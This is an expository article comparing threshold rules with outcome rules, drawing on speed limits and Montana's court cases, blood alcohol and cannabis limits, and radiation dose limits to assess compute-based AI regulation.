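# Regulating Technologies by One Measurable Quantity or by Outcomes

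## What separates a rule on one number from a rule on outcomes?

Governments can limit the harm a technology does in two broad ways. They can attach legal consequences to a measurable quantity, such as the speed of a car, the radiation dose a worker receives or the tons of sulphur dioxide a power station emits. Or they can forbid the harm itself, or a particular use of the technology, and leave people to work out how to comply. Most dangerous technologies are subject to both kinds of law. Regulators in the European Union and the United States have recently written rules for artificial intelligence based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but critics doubt that this number indicates closely enough how dangerous a model is.

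California law regulates driving too fast in several ways. Most of the state's highways have a maximum speed of 65 miles per hour. The state also has a "Basic Speed Law", reproduced in Los Angeles County Public Works' *Speed Limits*, which forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road, or at any speed that endangers people or property. The City of West Covina's *Engineering & Traffic Survey* points out that this law applies on every road, including those with a posted limit, so a driver doing 60 in thick fog can break it without exceeding the posted limit. (For a few years in the 1990s, Montana relied on this sort of duty alone by day.) A driver who carelessly causes a crash must also pay for the damage, regardless of speed.

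Many of California's lower speed limits, such as 25 mph in a residential district, combine a number with the basic speed law's duty to drive at a safe speed, and the number determines which side has the burden of proof. Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a speed within the limit is lawful unless someone clearly proves that it broke the basic speed law. A speed above the limit is unlawful unless the driver proves that it was safe in the conditions at the time.

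### The terms

A *threshold rule* is a rule whose legal effect depends on whether one measured quantity is above or below a stated number. If the law forbids crossing the number, as with a 65 mph speed limit, the threshold is a *ceiling*. If people may cross it but then take on duties such as reporting or testing, it is a *trigger*.

The best-known triggers in AI law concern *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two of them. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations and to share the results of tests in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its provider must then notify the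 European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Neither text banned training larger models, and the European one works by presumption, as California's lower speed limits do.

An *outcome rule*, such as liability for a crash, forbids or penalises the harm itself and leaves open how to avoid it. A *use rule* governs what people do with a technology, whatever its technical properties. The AI Act also lists use rules, under the heading of prohibited practices, and *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) mentions proposals to ban AI from processing job applications.

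Legislators limit speed to prevent deaths and injuries. Speed by itself injures nobody, but a police officer can measure it on a passing car and cannot measure deaths and injuries that way. A quantity that the law regulates because it stands in for an outcome officials cannot measure on the spot is a *proxy*.

### Means and ends, parts and wholes

The duty to drive prudently does not fit neatly into either category, because it contains no number and a driver can breach it without hurting anyone. Regulatory scholars have met many such cases, and by 2018 they had so many labels for types of rule that the labels were confusing. That year, a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, proposed a simpler scheme in *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*. The scheme sorts rules along two dimensions. A rule can command either a means (an action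 to take or avoid) or an end (a result to reach or avoid). It can also target either one contributor to a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro).

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level |
| Macro | Set up and carry out a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards |

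Each cell has its usual problems. An order to install a valve is easy for a firm to follow and for an inspector to check, but it is only indirectly related to safety and prevents firms from using better methods. An emissions limit lets the firm choose its method, but requires monitoring equipment that may be expensive or unreliable. A required safety programme suits dangers whose results are hard to measure, provided the regulator has staff able to judge a firm's plans. The general duty in the last cell, which comes from the US Occupational Safety and Health Act, addresses the harm directly, but the penalty usually comes after the accident, and some firms will take the chance that no accident happens. A rule requiring prudent driving is closest to that cell.

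Coglianese and Crum apply the same grid to AI and favour the safety programme. They argue that regulators can set a fixed test for a product with a settled purpose, so an AI-assisted brake can face the same test as any other brake. A general-purpose model is used to draft text, write code and do research, often for the same customer, and no uniform test covers what it might do.

The line between means and ends does not separate numbers from outcomes, because rules in more than one cell of the grid use numbers. An order to inspect equipment at a fixed interval sets a number for a means, while the sulphur limit sets one for a micro-level end. American fuel economy rules set a required average for a carmaker's whole fleet, which the National Academies count as macro because it targets fuel use directly rather than the weight of the car or the size of its engine.

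### Why "performance-based" misleads

Much of the writing on regulation uses the term *performance standard* for a rule that requires a stated result, usually on a test, and leaves the design to the regulated party. Officials like these standards because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply. But the National Academies found "performance-based" used for two different types of rule, emissions limits and safety-programme requirements, and the second requires no demonstrated performance. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the Academies' committee, and Thomas Menzies, who directed its staff, criticise regulators in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* for relying for years on such "ambiguous and often misleading" labels.

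The label also hides whether a rule limits the harm itself or a proxy for it. A limit on the nitrogen oxides in a truck's exhaust is a performance standard, or ends rule, because the maker may design the engine as it likes. It is also a threshold rule, because the regulator checks a number measured in a test. The harm is ozone in city air and the illness that follows, so the "outcome" this rule regulates is a proxy.

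A useful way to separate a rule on one number from a rule on outcomes is by how far the measured quantity is from the harm the rule is meant to prevent. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports on a workshop where regulators and researchers identified this distance as one of the main ways performance standards differ. A rule on a river's water quality is closer to the harm than a rule on what each pipe discharges. A duty to prevent injuries in plane crashes is closer than a requirement that aircraft have enough engine power to climb quickly.

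The workshop distinguished a rule's precision from its distance from the outcome it is meant to prevent. A railway might have to stop trackside plants from becoming "a fire hazard", or it might have to keep them at least three feet from the rails. The three-foot rule is more precise, but what it regulates is a little further removed from the outcome, fire. A rule can also be both precise and close to the outcome. The article's notes mention an extreme case, a limit on the number of injuries a factory may have in a year, which would be both a threshold rule and an outcome rule.

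Road deaths result from crashes, which depend partly on speed, which depends partly on engine power. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a similar chain for AI, in which a model's measured capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute is a more distant one. Distance from the outcome also matters for rules without numbers. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on racial variables in an AI system's data. The ban is simple to state, but a model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes that correlate with race.

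Closeness to the harm matters in choosing what to regulate, but so does observability, and lawmakers often cannot see the harm itself in time. Coglianese and colleagues note that an inspector can read a smokestack monitor continuously, but someone has to use a model to predict how well a nuclear plant will avoid a meltdown. For rare disasters, the quantities closest to the harm are the hardest to observe beforehand, so regulators choose something earlier in the causal chain that they can count.

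### What a rule costs to write and to apply

Legal economists draw a further distinction, according to when a law gets its content. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls a command a rule if lawmakers fix its content before people act, and a standard if a court or agency fixes it afterwards. The 65 mph maximum is a rule in this sense and "reasonable or prudent" is a standard. (A performance standard with a number in it is, confusingly, a rule.)

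Rules typically take more work to write than standards, because someone has to study the matter in advance and settle it, but they take less work to apply. Under a standard, each driver has to guess what a court would think prudent, and each court has to work it out again. Lawmakers write a law once, but people have to apply it in every case, so rules suit conduct that is frequent and much the same each time.

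Some invented figures make the trade plain. Suppose that choosing a speed limit takes $1,000,000 of studies and hearings, after which each case costs $50 to decide from a radar reading. Enacting "reasonable or prudent" costs $100,000, and each case then costs $500 in argument about fog and traffic. For *n* cases the two totals are:

- rule: 1,000,000 + 50*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 500*n*

The rule and the standard cost the same at 2,000 cases. With 200 cases, the rule costs $1.01 million and the standard costs $200,000. With 100,000 cases, the rule costs $6 million and the standard costs $50.1 million.

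The calculation so far leaves out the cost of mistakes. A fixed speed limit penalizes a careful driver who exceeds it on an empty road but not a reckless one who stays under it in fog. Lawyers call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion. If they cost on average $150 a case more than the mistakes courts make under the standard, the break-even point moves to 3,000 cases. At $450 a case or more, the rule never becomes cheaper than the standard. The extra cost per case is likely to be larger when the cases differ more from one another. If a technology changes quickly, lawmakers must also spend the million dollars again each time the number becomes outdated.

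By this reasoning, the largest AI models seem poorly suited to a rule, because only a handful of companies train them and the methods change from year to year. But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do, which favours numbers. A driver can read a sign, and a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, as Heim and Koessler observe.

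### Goodhart's law

In the example, the mismatch between the number and the harm is fixed. But the mismatch can grow once the number has legal force, because people change their behavior in response. The economist Charles Goodhart made the general point in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. He wrote that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Economists now call this Goodhart's law.

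*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. In its basic model, a regulator has a goal but can see only a proxy for it, and permits whatever scores above some cut-off on that proxy.

- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also means choosing by luck and noise, so a basketball team that drafts on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets players who are less good than their height suggested.
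- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy and the goal may no longer go together as they did in the ordinary range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- Causal: the regulator's own action changes the link between proxy and goal, as when someone places many windmills by a map of wind speeds and the windmills slow the wind.
- Adversarial: people with aims of their own work on the proxy, as in the perhaps legendary story of colonial India, where the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras for the reward.

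The regressional kind is unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the simplest case, the measure is the true value plus random error, *M* = *G* + error, and both parts are normally distributed around zero with the same spread. The best guess of the true value is then half the measured one, so something that scores 10 probably has a true value of about 5. A higher score still means a better result on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true value's, very large errors are common enough that, among the top scorers, a higher score goes with a worse result.

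The usual worry about threshold rules is *gaming*, which means deliberately improving the measured number without reducing the harm it stands for. Makers of diesel engines programmed them to run clean on the official test and dirtier on the road. Coglianese and Nash use this case in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* to argue that such rules are only as good as their tests.

A rule can also fail when companies comply honestly. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) describes the first American rules for child-resistant medicine bottles. Manufacturers met the standard, but adults also had trouble opening the bottles, and many left them open once they succeeded, which raised the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a test with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. In both cases, regulators measured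 one thing and left out another that mattered, and they took years to write broader tests.

### Three tests for a quantity

Heim and Koessler list the features they think make training compute useful to regulators. Three of these features can be used to test whether a quantity is a suitable basis for a rule.

The quantity a rule uses has to be measurable at a bearable cost and early enough to act on. It helps greatly if someone other than the regulated party can check the figure. Road deaths are not a useful measure for deciding whether a particular driver should slow down, because the figure arrives too late.

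The number has to be hard to game. Ideally, the cheapest way to lower it is to reduce the danger. The diesel limits failed this test, even though laboratories could measure exhaust well.

The quantity also has to be *tied to the risk* closely enough that a higher number reliably means more danger, even at values no one has observed yet. Engine power is easy to measure and fairly hard to fake, but it is a poor predictor of how someone will drive.

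How closely a number must track outcomes depends on how the law uses it. If a harmless model crosses a threshold that triggers reporting and testing, its developer has some extra work to do, whereas a ceiling at the same level would stop the project. Heim and Koessler call compute an "imperfect proxy" for risk and would therefore use it as a first filter to select models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

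## What do road rules show about numbers that track harm and numbers that do not?

Speed limits are based on the claim that deaths rise with speed, steeply and regularly enough for a legislature to pick a number. Researchers have tested that claim since the 1960s, mostly by counting crashes before and after a government changed a limit, and the results have supported it well. Traffic law also contains numbers with much weaker support, such as the limits some states set on cannabis in a driver's blood. Montana tried for three years to manage without a numerical daytime speed limit on its open roads.

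### The power model

The usual description of the link between speed and crashes is the *power model*, which Göran Nilsson of Sweden's road research institute developed from Swedish speed-limit trials. Nilsson (2004), in *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, builds it in two steps from the physics of moving cars, whose kinetic energy grows with the square of their speed. The model assumes that the number of crashes causing injury grows in the same proportion. It also assumes that the chance of an injury crash being fatal grows with the square of speed. Multiplying the two gives a fourth power:

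fatal crashes after = fatal crashes before × (mean speed after ÷ mean speed before)^4

If the mean speed of traffic rises by 5%, the model predicts about 22% more fatal crashes, because these increase with the fourth power of mean speed (1.05^4 is 1.216). Injury crashes increase with the square of mean speed, so they rise by about 10%. If mean speed falls by 5%, the model predicts between 18% and 19% fewer fatal crashes.

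Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967 and tried different speed limits over the next five years. On roads where the limit rose from 90 to 110 km/h, fatal crashes rose by 50% and injury crashes by 30%. On comparison roads that stayed at 90, fatal crashes fell by 6% and injury crashes rose by 3%. The authorities took few speed measurements in those years, so the trials could not provide a precise estimate of the exponent.

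A better test came in 1979, when Sweden lowered the limit on some roads from 110 to 90 km/h to save fuel. Mean speed there fell from 105 to 94 km/h, for which the model predicts 36% fewer fatal crashes. Fatal crashes fell by 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 90%. This result is consistent with the fourth power, but also with a much weaker or stronger effect.

The formula predicts the same percentage fall in fatal crashes when traffic slows from 100 to 75 km/h as when it slows from 20 to 15, which is hard to believe because very few crashes at 20 km/h kill anyone. Elvik (2013), in *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model*, grouped 526 estimates from 115 studies by the speed of traffic before the change. The exponent for fatal crashes was 4.1 on rural roads and freeways and 2.6 on urban roads, though the urban figure is very uncertain. Elvik preferred an exponential curve, in which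 each extra km/h multiplies fatal crashes by about 1.07. On that curve, a 5% rise in speed means 41% more fatal crashes when traffic starts at 100 km/h and 19% more when it starts at 50.

The two curves fit the fatal-crash data almost equally well, and which one fits better depends on whether the analyst gives more weight to the more precise studies. Elvik therefore argues for the exponential curve partly because it fits the injury data better and partly because it is more plausible at low speeds.

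Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, estimated exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes, using only studies with data from after 2000 in which a government had changed a speed limit or its enforcement. These exponents are higher than the older ones, even though cars have gained better brakes and stability control since the Swedish trials, which might have weakened the link between speed and harm.

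| Estimate | Quantity | Exponent | Effect of a 5% rise in mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Fatal crashes | 4 | +22% |
| Elvik, rural roads and freeways | Fatal crashes | 4.1 | +22% |
| Elvik, urban roads | Fatal crashes | 2.6 | +14% |
| Elvik and colleagues | Deaths | 5.5 | +31% |

The newest figure is the least certain because it comes from only 18 estimates. Some of the estimates for high-speed roads were so extreme that together they implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate road deaths. Elvik and colleagues called that implausible and based their preferred figures on roads where traffic started at 95 km/h or less. They suggest that new safety systems may have made speed matter more, since a car with emergency brake assistance might avoid a crash at 50 km/h that it could not avoid at 55. This explanation is conjecture, but their data contain no evidence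 that speed has come to matter less.

All these figures describe the average speed of traffic, but police ticket individual drivers. The same meta-analysis therefore re-examined three Australian studies that compared the speeds of cars in crashes with the speeds of other cars. The curve for individual drivers had the same shape as the curve for traffic and was perhaps slightly flatter. But the Australian studies did not control for differences between drivers. People who speed may take other risks too, which could explain some of their higher crash risk.

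### After the American repeal

The United States changed its speed limits on a much larger scale. Congress imposed a national maximum of 55 mph in 1974, relaxed it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995, letting each state set its own.

In *Long-term effects of repealing the national maximum speed limit*, Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) attributed a 3.2% increase in road deaths between 1995 and 2005 to higher speed limits, using a regression model for counts. Their study covered all types of road. Faster interstates may draw drivers away from more dangerous country roads, and a study of interstates alone would miss the lives saved there. In the University of Illinois Chicago's *Higher Speed Limits Cost Lives*, Friedman put the increase at about 12,500 deaths in ten years.

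Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, studied a longer period, 1993 to 2017, and modelled each state's deaths per mile driven. The model controlled for time, unemployment, seat-belt use and the share of young people in the driving-age population. A maximum speed limit 5 mph higher was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and freeways.

The 8.5% increase is much smaller than the power model might seem to predict. If traffic averaging 65 mph sped up by 5 mph, the fourth power would give about 35% more fatal crashes. An 8.5% increase corresponds to traffic moving only about 2% faster. Part of the gap probably arises because a state's maximum applies to only some of its freeways. Drivers also change their speed by less than the limit changes. When Sweden cut its limit by 20 km/h in 1979, traffic slowed by 11 km/h. In the earlier trials,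 a 20 km/h difference in the limit changed traffic speed by only 5 to 7 km/h. The posted limit is therefore less directly related to harm than speed itself.

Neither American study was an experiment, and states that raised their limits may have differed from the others in ways the models did not capture. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction. Speed limits also affect more than crashes. van Benthem (2015), who used the federal changes of 1987 and 1995 as a natural experiment, lists pollution and fuel use among the drawbacks of higher limits and shorter journeys as the benefit. Drivers save time, but some of the harm falls on other people. A legislature has to weigh all these effects when it sets a single limit, and the best speed for saving fuel may not be the best for safety.

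### Montana without a daytime limit

After the repeal, Montana fell back on its "basic rule" for daytime driving on open roads instead of choosing a new limit. From December 1995, this 1955 law required drivers to go no faster than was reasonable in the conditions, a standard commonly called "reasonable and prudent". Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) lists what a driver had to take into account, including the traffic, the brakes and weight of the vehicle, the width and surface of the road and the view ahead. At night the law still set numerical limits of 65 mph on completed interstates and 55 mph elsewhere outside towns.

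At about 8 a.m. on a Sunday in March 1996, a highway patrol officer named Kenneth Breidenbach followed Rudy Stanko's nearly new Camaro for eight miles at a steady 85 mph, then ticketed him. It was light, the road was dry and there was hardly any traffic. But the road was narrow, with hills, curves, some frost heaves and no shoulders. Breidenbach considered 85 mph unsafe there but offered no opinion on what speed would have been safe. He saw nothing wrong with Stanko's driving apart from the speed. Two juries in turn convicted Stanko, who appealed, arguing that the law did not specify how fast he could go.

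At the hearing that led to the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the judges asked the attorney general, Joseph Mazurek, what speed would have been lawful at the spot in question, and he could not give a number. He confirmed that the roughly 190 officers patrolling the state's roads had no specific guidelines on when a speed became illegal. One judge then asked at what speed the driver of a new car on a clear, dry interstate with light traffic could be sure of obeying the law. Mazurek replied that it would depend on the place and the officer. When the judge concluded that a driver could not know, Mazurek agreed, "but you have a lot of good guidance" in the statute.

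On 23 December 1998 the court ruled for Stanko by four votes to three. Constitutional due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and to give the police at least minimal guidance against arbitrary enforcement. The majority held that the basic rule failed both requirements when used as a speed limit. The law listed factors but gave no method for weighing them against one another. To work out a reasonable speed, a driver would have to compare stopping distances with sight distances, which the court regarded as a job for highway engineers.

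Stopping distances support the court's view of how demanding that job is. A car at 85 mph covers about 125 feet a second. If the driver takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road (at 0.7 of the acceleration due to gravity), the car needs roughly 530 feet to stop. Breidenbach had kept Stanko in view from between 249 and 374 feet behind, and the majority took this to mean that Stanko could see at least that far ahead. Whether 85 mph was safe depended on how much further he could see at each crest, and the judgment contains no measurement of that.

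Chief Justice Turnage dissented, observing that other citizens had apparently understood the rule for 43 years. For about half of that time, however, they also had a numerical national limit. Justice Regnier, joined by Justice Gray, thought the case was easy. Breidenbach had testified that a car at 85 mph could not stop for an obstruction beyond the crest of a hill, and ranchers used that road to take hay to their cattle. Regnier's argument about safety is strong, but seven judges with time to study the same evidence could not agree on whether the law clearly prohibited 85 mph there, so it is hard to say that a driver should have known.

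The Montana Supreme Court soon applied its ruling to much higher speeds. The next day, in *State v. Stanko* (1998), it threw out another of Stanko's speeding convictions, this one for 102 mph. The officer had testified that the patrol's manual basically left enforcement to each officer's good judgment. A week after the first ruling, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) relied on it again in the case of a driver named Leuchtman. The state had argued that anyone driving over 100 mph should know it was illegal, but the court found no need to decide the point.

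Robert King and Cass Sunstein's *Doing Without Speed Limits* (1999) analyses Montana as a natural experiment in replacing a rule with a standard, as Kaplow uses those terms. Kaplow thought rules better suited to frequent conduct, and speeding is frequent. Montana's legislature set no numerical limit, so each officer had to choose one separately.

### What happened to deaths in Montana

Numerical speed limits took effect on 28 May 1999. That day, the Associated Press linked the growing support for them to road deaths, which had reached 265 in 1997, the most since the early 1980s. Al Goke, who ran the state's traffic safety bureau, told the AP that the old law had been "like an invitation" to people who wanted to see how fast their cars could go.

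Yearly road deaths in Montana did not closely follow changes in speed-limit law. The federal government counted 215 deaths in 1995, when the national limit applied for nearly the whole year. The count fell to 200 in 1996, the first full year without a numeric daytime limit, then rose to 265 in 1997 and dropped to 237 in 1998 under the same law. In 2002, three years after numeric limits returned, it was about 270.

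Anyone who blames the basic rule for the deaths in 1997 therefore has to explain why it did not have the same effect in 1996. It may have taken a year for drivers to realise what they could get away with, and for word to reach the out-of-state drivers Goke had in mind. Under the power model, speed alone could have raised deaths from 200 to 265 only if traffic statewide had become about 7% faster within a year. Goke's remark is an impression and does not establish an increase that large.

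Chance does not fully explain the 1997 jump in Montana's road deaths either. If deaths were independent and the state could expect about 220 a year, the total would typically vary by about 15 up or down, and the jump was much larger. Several people often die in one crash, which makes the totals more erratic, and the weather, the amount of driving and the amount of drinking also change from year to year. Montana is therefore weak evidence on whether abolishing a speed limit kills people. The Swedish and national American studies are much better evidence because they cover far more traffic and partly account for other causes.

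### The duty of care beside the limit

The court that found the basic rule too vague still upheld two convictions of the same man for reckless driving, in a second *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), decided on 24 December. He had driven at 117 and 121 mph, both times coming over the crest of a hill on a narrow road. Stanko argued that nobody had been hurt and that he was used to high speeds from racing stock cars. The judges answered that the offence required "willful or wanton disregard" for safety, not an injury. They added that other road users, such as farmers moving machinery and parents with small children, had not agreed to drive on a racetrack.

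Justice Trieweiler, who had written the ruling against the basic rule the day before, agreed with the result but objected to the majority's hint that speed alone might sometimes prove recklessness. He asked whether a reckless speed would be the same in a new Porsche and an old Dodge, or in good weather and bad, and concluded that "speed without regard to other surrounding circumstances is meaningless". His two opinions are consistent. Speed is a poor measure of how dangerously someone is driving unless the conditions are also known, but a state that means to punish drivers for speed alone has to tell them the limit first.

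A 75 mph limit is the same on ice as on dry concrete, and it does not change for a blind crest, worn tyres or a driver who has been awake all night. The power model is consistent with this, because it describes how the total number of crashes changes when traffic speeds up and everything else stays the same. This makes it a good guide for setting a road's speed limit, though it is poor for judging a particular driver in fog.

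Montana's legislature responded by enacting both kinds of rule. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1999) set a maximum of 75 mph on interstates outside larger towns, and 70 mph by day and 65 by night on most other roads. The same section required drivers to go slower when traffic, visibility, weather or the road made it necessary. This duty can now only lower the permitted speed, so a driver doing 85 on an empty interstate can no longer argue that the conditions were perfect. California drivers can make that argument for some of that state's lower limits.

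Montana has since changed its numerical speed limit but has hardly changed the duty to drive carefully and prudently. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets a maximum of 80 mph on rural interstates, and its sentence stating that duty is the same as in 1999. Montana Code Annotated's *Speed Restrictions* (2026) keeps the maximum at 80 mph.

American states generally keep a duty of care alongside their posted speed limits, and Montana's cases suggest why the combination works. Officers can enforce a numerical limit thousands of times a year without arguing about sight lines. The duty of care covers the smaller number of cases in which someone drives dangerously at a legal speed, or so dangerously that a speeding fine would be too light.

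### Alcohol and cannabis

Lawmakers have set the same kind of limit for two drugs, with very different results. Every US state makes it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more (0.05% in Utah), even if the driver shows no sign of impairment. Lawyers call this a *per se* limit. A driver below it can still be guilty of driving while impaired, so here too a general duty applies alongside the limit.

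The evidence for the alcohol limit goes back to the early 1960s, when Robert Borkenstein and colleagues tested about 6,000 drivers involved in crashes in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and compared them with more than 7,000 who were not. The risk of a crash climbed steeply at higher concentrations. Blomberg and colleagues repeated the comparison in California and Florida for *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (2005), matching each driver in a crash with two others who passed the same place at the same time of day. They estimated the following risks compared with a sober driver:

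| Blood alcohol | Relative crash risk |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 |
| 0.08% | 2.7 |
| 0.10% | 4.8 |
| 0.15% | 22 |

In *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (2015), Compton and Berning of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported a third study of this type, covering more than 3,000 drivers involved in crashes in Virginia Beach. They estimated that crash risk was about 4 times the sober level at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% and about 12 times at 0.15%. The studies differ on how high the risk is, but in all of them it rises at an increasing rate as people drink more. A legislature can therefore debate whether to set the limit at 0.05% or 0.08%, knowing that the lower limit will also catch less dangerous drivers.

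The blood level of THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis, is an unreliable sign of impairment. It peaks within minutes of smoking and drops sharply over the next hour or two, but the person may remain impaired for several hours, so an occasional user can have a low level while still impaired. THC also dissolves in fat and seeps back into the blood slowly, so a daily user can have a measurable level days after last smoking, when sober. The delay between a traffic stop and a blood test makes the result even less reliable, because the level can fall in the meantime.

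Cannabis makes people drive worse. Marcotte and colleagues, in *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users' Perception of Safety* (2022), gave 191 regular users either a placebo or a cannabis cigarette and tested them in a driving simulator. Those who had smoked THC drove worse on average, but the amount of THC in their blood after smoking did not predict how well they drove, as it would need to for a legal limit to work.

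Studies of real crashes find at most a small average increase in risk. The drivers in Virginia Beach who tested positive for THC were about 25% more likely to have crashed than those who did not, but the difference disappeared once Compton and Berning adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and alcohol. *The effects of cannabis intoxication on motor vehicle collision revisited and revised* (Rogeberg and Elvik, 2016) pooled a larger set of studies and estimated the increase at roughly 20% to 40%. These averages probably understate the danger from someone who has just smoked, because people who smoked the day before can also test positive.

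Several governments have set THC limits for drivers anyway. In Washington and Montana, driving with 5 nanograms per millilitre of blood is an offence in itself. In Colorado, a jury may infer impairment from the same level, but the defendant can try to show that the inference is wrong. Canada has one offence starting at 2 nanograms and a more serious one at 5. Germany, after legalising cannabis in 2024, raised its limit from 1 nanogram to 3.5, measured in blood serum. Nevada dropped its THC limit for most misdemeanour cases in 2021.

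About a dozen American states forbid driving with any detectable amount of THC or the substances it breaks down into. This rule is easy to enforce, but courts can convict a driver who has been sober for days. Most other states set no THC limit, so prosecutors must prove impairment from the person's driving, an officer's observations and roadside tests of balance and attention. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity set up by the American motoring association, recommended a similar approach in 2016, after it compared the test results of arrested drivers and found no THC level that separated the impaired from the rest. However, psychologists developed the roadside tests in the 1970s mainly to detect alcohol, and people who have taken no drugs sometimes fail them.

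## How does a radiation dose limit work when harm at low doses is uncertain?

Radiation limits have a weaker basis than the power model of speed, which rests on crashes that researchers counted at ordinary driving speeds. Large doses of radiation clearly cause cancer, but most people who work with radiation receive small ones, and any cancers these cause are too few to distinguish from the cancers people get anyway. Regulators therefore assume that the risk measured at high doses shrinks in proportion to the dose. They also require employers to keep doses below the legal maximum where that is reasonable, a duty US regulators now propose to drop.

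### How the regulated number is built

A radar gun measures a car's speed, but no instrument measures *effective dose*, the quantity behind most radiation limits. It is a calculated figure. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, is an independent body of specialists, and nearly all national rules follow its advice. The current method of calculation comes from ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) and has three steps:

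1. Find the absorbed dose in each organ, which is the energy the radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. The unit is the gray (Gy), or one joule per kilogram.
2. Multiply by a weight for the type of radiation: 1 for X-rays and gamma rays, 20 for alpha particles, which do more damage for the same energy. The result is in sieverts (Sv).
3. Multiply each organ's figure by a weight for that organ's share of the total harm from irradiating the whole body evenly, and add up the organs. The organ weights sum to 1.

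Suppose a worker inhales dust that gives the lungs 1 milligray of alpha radiation. Multiplying by the radiation weight of 20 gives 20 millisieverts (mSv), and multiplying that by the lungs' weight of 0.12 gives an effective dose of 2.4 mSv. A milligray of gamma rays spread evenly over the whole body gives an effective dose of 1 mSv, so by this measure the dust is 2.4 times as dangerous.

Experts choose the weights by judgement from incomplete data, average them over both sexes and all ages, and revise them over time. ICRP gave the breast a weight of 0.15 in 1977, 0.05 in 1990 and 0.12 in 2007. An X-ray dose of 10 milligrays to the breasts alone therefore counted as an effective dose of 1.5 mSv, then 0.5, then 1.2, although the danger to the patient had not changed. In this respect, effective dose is like a capability index, which combines an AI model's results on many benchmarks into one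 score.

The index lets one limit cover every mixture of radiation. Before 1977, regulators mostly limited radiation from outside the body separately from radioactive material that people breathed in or swallowed. Now a worker's badge provides an estimate of the external dose, and specialists add an internal dose, which they estimate by modeling how inhaled material moves through the body.

Effective dose applies only to cancer and heritable damage, where a higher dose makes the illness more likely but no more severe. Skin burns and some other injuries appear only above a threshold dose to the affected tissue, so regulators set separate limits for them. ICRP (2021) concluded that absorbed dose would be a better quantity for those limits.

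### The linear no-threshold model and its rivals

Under the *linear no-threshold model* (LNT), the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, down to zero. Some scientists think cells repair all the damage below a threshold dose. Others believe that small doses protect against cancer, an idea called hormesis. A few argue that small doses do more harm per unit than large ones.

Most of what is known about the harm from radiation comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers followed 86,611 of them between 1950 and 2003. Of these, 10,929 died of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers), and the researchers attributed 527 of the deaths to radiation. The review *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation* reports that in this group, a dose of 1 gray raised the death rate from solid cancer at age 70 by 42% for people exposed at 30. If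 the increase is proportional to dose, 10 milligrays would raise the rate by 0.42%.

For most cancers in the survivors, a straight line adequately describes how risk rises with dose. The latest analyses suggest that the curve for solid cancers may bend upwards, which would mean less harm per unit of dose at low doses than at high ones. For one common skin cancer, a model with a threshold at 0.63 gray fits better than a straight line.

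Data from the bomb survivors cannot settle what happens at 10 mSv because the effect would be tiny. ICRP uses a fatal cancer risk of about 5% per sievert, roughly half the slope in the bomb data, to allow for a weaker effect at low doses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), citing a National Academies report, says about 20% of Americans die of solid cancer anyway. At ICRP's estimate, a dose of 10 mSv would raise that to 20.05%. A study would need about 5 million exposed people and as many unexposed for that difference to be twice its standard error. At 100 mSv, it would need about 50,000 of each. Even with enough people, a small difference in smoking between the groups could hide or mimic the effect.

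Nuclear workers offer a more direct test, because they receive small doses over many years and wear badges that record them. The INWORKS study pools workers from France, Britain and the United States. *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis* reports an earlier analysis of 308,297 of them, which found a slope of 0.47 per gray for deaths from solid cancer, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.79. David Richardson and colleagues updated the study in 2023 and estimated the slope at 0.52. The slope roughly doubled when they counted only cumulative doses below 100 milligrays, though that estimate was much less certain.

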